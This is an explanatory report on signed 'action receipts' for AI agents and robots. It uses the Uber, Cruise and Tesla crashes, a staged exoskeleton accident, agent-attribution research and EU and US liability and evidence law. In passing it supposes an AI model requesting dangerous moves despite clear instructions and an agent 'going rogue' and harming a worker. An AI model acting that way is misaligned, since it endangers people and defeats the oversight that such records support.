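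When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator during the delay. By the end of it, the car could not avoid the pedestrian within the software's braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe.

The recorded speeds suggest that the delay was only part of the cause. Based on those speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so even without the delay, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h.

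Another possible cause was that Uber's software switched off Volvo's original emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with that braking switched on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

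Different records answered different questions:

| Question | Record that settled it |
|---|---|
| Did the car detect her? | Time-stamped detections in the software's log |
| Why didn't it brake? | Logged classifications, predicted paths and plans, together with the software's design |
| Was the log right about the car's motion? | Volvo's own modules, which recorded 8 to 15 s around the impact |
| Was the operator watching the road? | Cabin video, which showed her looking down from 6 s until about 1 s before impact |
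| Was she using the work tablet, as she told investigators? | The tablet's log, which showed no use near the time of the crash |
| Was her phone account playing a programme? | Streaming companies' records, which showed that it was |

Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the planned slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The video also made the road look much darker than it was. In a police test at the site, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away.

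Action receipts would have made the software's log easier to trust. Uber supplied the log. The NTSB could use Volvo's modules to confirm how the car moved, but not how the software had classified the woman. Checkpoints held outside Uber would have let the NTSB test whether anyone had edited those classifications after the crash.

Receipts written only when the car acted would have left out much of the explanation, though. The classification changed several times while the car drove on, so only a continuous record could show those changes. The one-second delay was a decision not to brake, and it would have needed its own record, as a refused tool call does. A receipt also couldn't have shown where the operator was looking.

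The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Findings about supervision depend on company policies and training records, so anyone investigating the arm should ask for those too. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil claims for damages, so lawyers in those cases need access to the underlying records.

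### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report on Cruise's response to the accident, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

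According to Exponent, the taxi began braking 0.25 s before it hit the woman at 30 km/h, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The taxi's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to this side collision by starting to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but the software's map marked the lane's edge wrongly. The taxi stopped 1.78 s after the impact and set off again 0.05 s later with the woman underneath. It reached 12 km/h and dragged her about 6 m. The resistance from her body triggered the traction control, and the software stopped the taxi because the left rear wheel was rotating differently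 from the others.

The recorded collision type explained why the taxi moved off, and the wheel data explained why it stopped. Of the three records, only the left side camera footage showed that a person was underneath, because her feet and lower legs stayed in view throughout. The software had briefly detected her legs but was not tracking them.

Cruise had the evidence before the authorities did. The police let Cruise take the taxi back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system didn't notify anyone at Cruise until 6:28. By then, a contractor had photographed a trail of blood at the scene, and an engineer had told colleagues at 3:45 that the taxi had moved after the impact.

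More than 100 Cruise employees had received this information before the company met officials later that day. In its first meetings with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise did not mention the dragging. Its staff intended to rely on the full video to show what happened, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three meetings that day. Fortune (2024) reports that, in early messages, Cruise told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

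Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, among other failings, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own. Smith also notes that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.

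Quinn Emanuel could not establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the DMV, because nobody had kept the right records. The available records showed which employees had opened the accident database, but not which photographs they had looked at. A signed record of each disclosure, with a hash of the file, would show which video Cruise had sent, though not what appeared on an official's screen over a bad connection.

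Action receipts would have made the pull-over harder to overlook, because the stop and the pull-over would have had separate receipts in one chain. A regulator who received only the stop receipt could have asked for the next one. On its own, the stop receipt would have been as misleading as the short video. Cruise's press team, which did not yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped completely right after the impact, and a valid stop receipt would have seemed to confirm it.

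The receipt for the pull-over would also have contained the software's mistake. It would have had a valid signature and listed "side collision" as the reason, with no record of a person under the car, so an investigator would still have needed the video.

### What staged accidents revealed

Robot accidents rarely have such detailed public reports. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory to test how well a recorder helps investigators. A volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the arms lift. In the script, the wearer scuffles with a co-worker, who falls and hurts his back. Later, the wearer is lifting a box alone when it drops on his face. Two investigators who didn't know the script interviewed the participants and studied the data from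 an ethical black box, the robot recorder described earlier.

The black box stored 12 values once a second: six from the muscle sensors and the commands based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. On the day of the accident, a fault stopped it from capturing any muscle data.

The investigators could not establish whether the wearer had pushed his co-worker. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which counted against a push, but without the muscle readings they had little confidence in that conclusion. The readings were also a second apart, so they could have missed a short shove.

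The investigators were far more certain about the falling box. Every value went to zero at that moment, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous, but later concede that a broken recorder could also produce zeros. The investigators therefore asked for a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. The arm's recorder could include one in its regular checkpoints.

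The draft black box standard would not have guaranteed the missing muscle data. Winfield and colleagues require records of the robot's operation to include the clock time and checksum, but leave commands, joint positions, sensor readings and decisions optional. A manufacturer could follow the standard and still leave an investigator with almost nothing to work from. Every manufacturer should at least publish which optional fields its robot records.

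The investigators later wished they had looked at the data before the interviews, because they would have asked more precise questions. They also warned that data can be persuasive while showing only part of what happened. A sensible compromise is to let witnesses give their own account first, then study the data, and then interview them again. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and asked for a tool that could plot it or play it back.

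The staged accident was a single trial with scripted events and a two-person team that had no exoskeleton specialist. It is therefore better evidence of what investigators need than of how often they would succeed.

The 2020 framework also cites a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents involving robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while somebody was dealing with a fault. These figures are old, but they suggest that receipts covering only an agent's commands could miss many accidents. An investigator also needs records of moves made with the hand-held control and of who was working on the machine.

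### Recovering what an agent did without logs

When the receipts for a group of agents are missing, the text they produced may still show which agent wrote what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to recover this. As each agent writes, its software slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it chooses, in a pattern set by that agent's secret key. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window along the text, score how well each agent's pattern fits, and mark where the best match changes.

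In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues report the results for groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent, or down a tree:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens (words or parts of words) matched to the right agent | 82% to 87% |
| Overlap between recovered and true passages | 0.81 to 0.84 out of 1 |
| Similarity between the recovered and true order of handovers | 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1 |

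The team also damaged transcripts of failed tasks by removing the agents' names, scrambling the boundaries between their turns, or replacing sensitive information with placeholders. The method rebuilt the transcripts that lacked names and then identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. An investigator who relied on it would still blame the wrong agent, or none, in more than three-quarters of cases.

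The method works only if somebody installed it before the accident and the agents' software applied it faithfully. It recovers who wrote a passage and the order of passages in the final text, but not which tools the agents called or how they actually communicated. It also can't show whether anyone followed a rule.

It would probably not help with receipt 319, because a call to `move_part` is very short and its fixed format leaves the model little choice of words in which to hide a pattern. The controller's log and the video are much better evidence of what the arm did.

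Recording actions as they happen looks more practical than recovering them later. *Auditable Agents* also reports tests of a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The program added a median of 8.3 ms per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The research group that ran these experiments built the tools itself and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

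## Using receipts to decide who is liable

The investigation left three possible explanations for the worker's broken wrist: an old scanner reading, a badly written rule, or somebody's approval. A court still has to decide whether the worker gets compensation and who pays. The possible defendants are the developer of the AI model, the integrator that connected the agent to the arm, the arm's maker, and the employer that operates the cell.

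### What a claimant has to show

To win a negligence claim, the worker must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care and was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that this breach caused damage. In a product liability claim, the worker must show a defect in the product instead of a breach, so even a careful maker can be liable. In most US states and in Germany, accident insurance largely replaces negligence claims against the employer, so the worker is more likely to sue the makers of the arm and the software.

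| Defendant | Possible breach or defect | Useful receipt fields | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model requests dangerous moves despite clear instructions | Model version, hash of the instructions, request, earlier refusals | The developer's tests and known failures |
| Integrator | The software accepts a command it should refuse, or turns a safe request into a dangerous command | Request and command, rule, pre-state and its age | Design documents, and who wrote the rule |
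| Machine maker | The controller, scanner or brake doesn't work as promised | Machine identity, limits read from the controller, reported outcome, joint data | Brake tests, similar accidents elsewhere |
| Employer | Poor maintenance, badly chosen limits, a careless approval | Delegation, approval, latest intervention, active alarms | Service records, training, staffing |

The missing receipt 319 weakens the worker's case most on causation. If it showed an old scanner reading, that would point to the integrator, or to the scanner's maker if the scanner had sent a stored value. A bad rule would point to whoever wrote it, though the rule's hash doesn't identify who that was. An approval would point to the employer. Without the receipt, the worker can show that somebody's failure caused the injury but not whose.

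Receipts add little evidence of damage, which X-rays and wage slips prove better. A force reading in the receipt might help if a defendant argues that the contact was too gentle to break a bone.

A court can still reach a decision when a limit check ends in "undecided." American and English civil courts ask what is more likely than not. If a claim depended on the 48 N reading discussed earlier, which left a 9% chance that the arm had exceeded 50 N, the claimant would lose on that point. Many courts in continental Europe require something closer to certainty. There, a 91% chance that the arm stayed within the limit might not satisfy the judge, so whoever had to prove the point could lose.

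### The new European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), changes who has to prove what. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, including the arm in the example, which was already working in November. Suppose instead that the same accident happens with an arm sold in January 2027.

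The new Directive counts software as a product, so the model's developer can be a defendant. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The arm's maker is liable for defective components that it built in or agreed to, alongside the component's maker. As under the Machinery Regulation, an employer that writes its own tool software or substantially modifies the arm can count as a manufacturer. None of them can limit this liability towards the injured person by contract, so a model developer's terms of use can't take away the worker's claim.

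The Directive covers injuries and damage to private property or private data, but not a factory's spoiled batch. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent damage, such as the cell's scanner, the court also considers whether it failed to prevent that damage.

Under Article 9, once the worker has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The worker should ask for the state records and salts as well as the receipts.

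Article 10 still requires the worker to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it adds several presumptions:

| If | The court presumes | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | The integrator has receipt 319 and withholds it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | The arm lacks a required protective stop |
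| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The arm moves without any command |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | The software ignores the scanner, and the arm hits somebody in the zone |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Experts can't explain why the software let the arm move |

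The defendant can rebut any of these. A complete receipt might do that, for example by showing that the software refused a command and somebody moved the arm with the hand-held control.

The first presumption may not help the worker if the receipts have been deleted or if someone other than the defendant holds them. It penalises a defendant for failing to disclose evidence at its disposal, and a company may argue that a deleted receipt is no longer at its disposal. The insurer's checkpoint proves that the records of receipt 319 existed on the day of the accident, but not that anybody still had them when the worker sued. Article 9 binds only the parties to a product claim, so if the employer holds the receipts and is not a defendant, the worker needs another power under national law to get them. If the arm's maker keeps no records of its own, it may have nothing to disclose.

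A missing log would not easily trigger the second presumption either. The Machinery Regulation will require some logs, but the worker would have to argue that a logging duty is meant to prevent wrist injuries.

Version numbers matter for the defences available to manufacturers and developers. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect lies in software or updates that remain under its control. A model developer can also argue that the integrator's design or instructions caused the defect. The receipt's hash of the agent's instructions would show which instructions the agent was using, provided that somebody had kept a copy of them.

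The worker has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which company was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. All these periods are much longer than the six months that the AI Act requires logs to be kept. Ten years of this cell's receipts would take up less than 6 GB, so they don't need to be deleted sooner to save storage.

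National law still governs negligence claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies that sell or use high-risk AI to disclose information about it. Those companies could have included the employer that holds the receipts. The directive would also have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

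The Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a worker in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national law or argue that the court should interpret the old one in line with the directive.

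### Getting a receipt into an American court

In a US federal court, the party offering a receipt must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace a live witness in some cases. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that the system that produced the record gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), the certificate covers data copied from a device, usually by showing that the hashes of the copy and the original match.

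Receipts make the second kind of certificate more useful. Ordinarily, matching hashes show only that the copy is the same as the file on the device when somebody copied it, perhaps months after the accident. If a signed receipt already contained the footage's hash and an outsider held a checkpoint from the afternoon of the accident, the match shows that the footage has not changed since that afternoon.

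An authentic receipt can still be wrong, because a faulty scanner can put a wrong reading into it. The rule-makers' note to Rule 902(13), as quoted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), says that a certificate "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The other side can therefore accept that the receipt is genuine and still dispute the sensor's accuracy.

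The hearsay rule is a separate obstacle. It generally keeps out statements that people made outside court, and courts usually don't treat a purely automatic reading as a statement. But a shift leader who types "trolley, not a person" to override a warning is making a statement. A court may still admit it as a business record under Rule 803(6) if someone with knowledge made it at the time as a regular part of the company's work and nothing suggests that it is untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's account of an accident as a business record because the railway had collected it with litigation in mind. Receipts written for every move are more likely to qualify than a report that the employer writes after an injury.

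Some receipt fields contain conclusions, such as a "remote" likelihood of injury, rather than readings. When a human expert relies on AI output, Rule 702 requires proof that the method is reliable. But according to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely covers a witness without expertise who repeats an AI system's conclusion (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

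Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying the expert standard to "machine-generated" output. Many commenters found that term too broad, and opinion was divided on whether the rule was needed. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to ordinarily require an expert, but didn't put it forward. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium on the rule for October. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

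A designer can still learn from the draft. Its definition of AI includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, which could cover the cell's risk-checking software. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask which records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A receipt that records the rule, its version and the input state helps answer all three questions.

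The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under that rule, a party that claimed AI had fabricated the overhead video would need evidence, and the other side would then have to show that the video was more likely than not authentic. A hash signed on the day of the accident would help show that.

### When the data is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit it was expecting or already fighting. It applies if the data is lost because the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the data can't be restored or replaced. The rules "do not demand perfection", the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016). If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to cure that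 harm. The court must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data before it can presume that the data was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or end the case.

Suppose the employer's disk failed an hour after the accident, destroying receipt 319. The insurer's checkpoint would prove the loss, but probably not an intention to hide anything. Evidence that an administrator had deleted exactly those three records the next morning would be far more damaging. The EU presumption has no stated intent requirement, so a company that innocently failed to disclose a receipt it had could face the presumption in Europe but avoid the harshest sanctions in America.

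Rewriting records is worse than losing them. The *Order Granting Sanctions* (2026) in a case against the City of Los Angeles recounts the court's finding that the city had altered and created relevant documents during the litigation. It took a forensic examination to establish the extent of the changes and inventions. Checkpoints held by an outside party would have helped to find the altered records, but would not have helped to find invented documents that had never been part of a chain.

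### Benavides v. Tesla

A well-documented recent dispute over a machine's records began on the evening of 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay in charge. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 72 km/h on that type of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 100 km/h. He dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction.

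The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. It sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 s before the impact and showed a visual alert. The car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was seriously injured.

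The car's computer had packed its camera and sensor data into a file called a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot almost immediately, Tesla's server confirmed that it had arrived, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's control units to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted.

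The victims' lawyers began asking for the data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers by its usual identifiers for such files, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024, the lawyers obtained the control units from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the unit that held the snapshot. A hacker advising the lawyers objected, because starting the unit could trigger updates that overwrote the data. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the deleted material, along with the confirmation from Tesla's server.

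The server's confirmation served as a checkpoint because it was the only proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. The snapshot on the car showed only what the car had detected.

The victims asked the court to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). She found that Tesla had negligently failed to find data it had possessed from the start, but the evidence didn't persuade her that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The victims also had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and testing it. She decided the motion under Rule 37(b), which deals with disobeying court orders, rather than the rule on lost data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui,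 a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database.

Both sides used the recovered data at the trial. A video made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 52 m away and a pedestrian about 35 m away. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers those distances in 1.9 s and 1.3 s. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The victims argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. The same accurate record supported both arguments because it showed what the car had detected but not how a safe car should have responded.

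In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, puts the compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

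Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Reuters, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber's page *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer, so the verdict may still change.

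### Why a company might record less

Tesla's records helped the case against it. They showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving during his three months with the car. He often got around them by parking, shifting back into drive and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded the misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access to Autopilot. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that it's safer not to collect such data.

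Neither the American nor the European disclosure rules fully address a company that never records the state of things before its AI system acts. Rule 37(e) punishes only the loss of data that existed, and Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal.

Whether a company saves money by keeping no records depends on how courts treat their absence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company is at fault in 40 of every 100 accidents and that full records would always reveal this. Keeping no records saves it money if claimants then win only 25 cases, but recording saves it money if presumptions in claimants' favor raise that number to 60. The European presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove could encourage recording in this way, but it applies only where the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely.

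The calculation also shows why voluntary recording isn't enough. Under either rule, a company at fault in 10 out of 100 accidents would gain from keeping records, while one at fault in 70 would avoid keeping them. The companies whose machines most need investigating therefore have the strongest reason to keep no receipts. This makes legal duties to record hard to replace, although the current ones cover only part of a receipt.

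Insurers could help by making receipts a condition of cover and holding the checkpoints. They have a direct interest, because under the Directive an insurer that has paid the worker and taken over the claim can sue the manufacturer. But ordinary insurance practice can destroy evidence. After the Tesla verdict, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advised drivers to ask their insurer to put a wrecked car on hold until they know what happened, rather than let it go as a total loss. An employer should likewise ask its insurer to put a damaged controller on hold.

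Missing records can also damage a company that did nothing deliberate. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information" for the defence, but the jury also heard that Tesla had been unable to find it for years. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably influenced the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant in its request for a new trial. Nobody can say how the jury would have decided if Tesla had produced the data in 2023.

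### Blaming the agent

A company might argue instead that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. It called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost the case in 2024. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 German ruling that holds Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check them. Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Neither case involved machinery, and the German ruling may not be final.

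The Product Liability Directive also makes only people and organisations liable. If a receipt names `cell4-planner` as the agent, the claimant still has to find out who built and deployed that software.

A negligence claim may still fail against every company in the chain if they were all careful and the agent did something harmful anyway. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence suits harm by agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. A strict product liability claim would have a better chance, provided that the worker could show a defect.

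### The person who clicked "approve"

Receipts identify the person who approved a move more clearly than anyone else involved. Critics can reasonably object that this makes a shift leader the easiest person to blame for a system that others designed. The Tempe crash supports this objection, since the test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. In the Florida case, the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver.

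Compensation works differently from criminal charges. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, so the employer is likely to pay for the shift leader's mistake. In Europe, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the worker. If a court applied that rule to the compensation in the Tesla case, Tesla would owe the victims the full $129 million rather than a third of it, and would have to recover any share from McGee separately. An injured worker who had approved the move themselves could receive less, because the Directive allows a reduction for the injured person's own fault.

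The records can also protect the approver. Suppose the shift leader approved the 14:03:38 move 0.8 s after the request appeared, and had approved all 150 earlier requests that day just as quickly. That receipt alone makes the shift leader look careless, but the whole series shows that nobody was really checking and that the employer could have known, much as McGee's 23 strikeouts showed that Tesla had known about his inattention. The shift leader can make this argument only if the approval record includes the times of the request and the answer, the information on the screen, and any warning the software hid or never raised.
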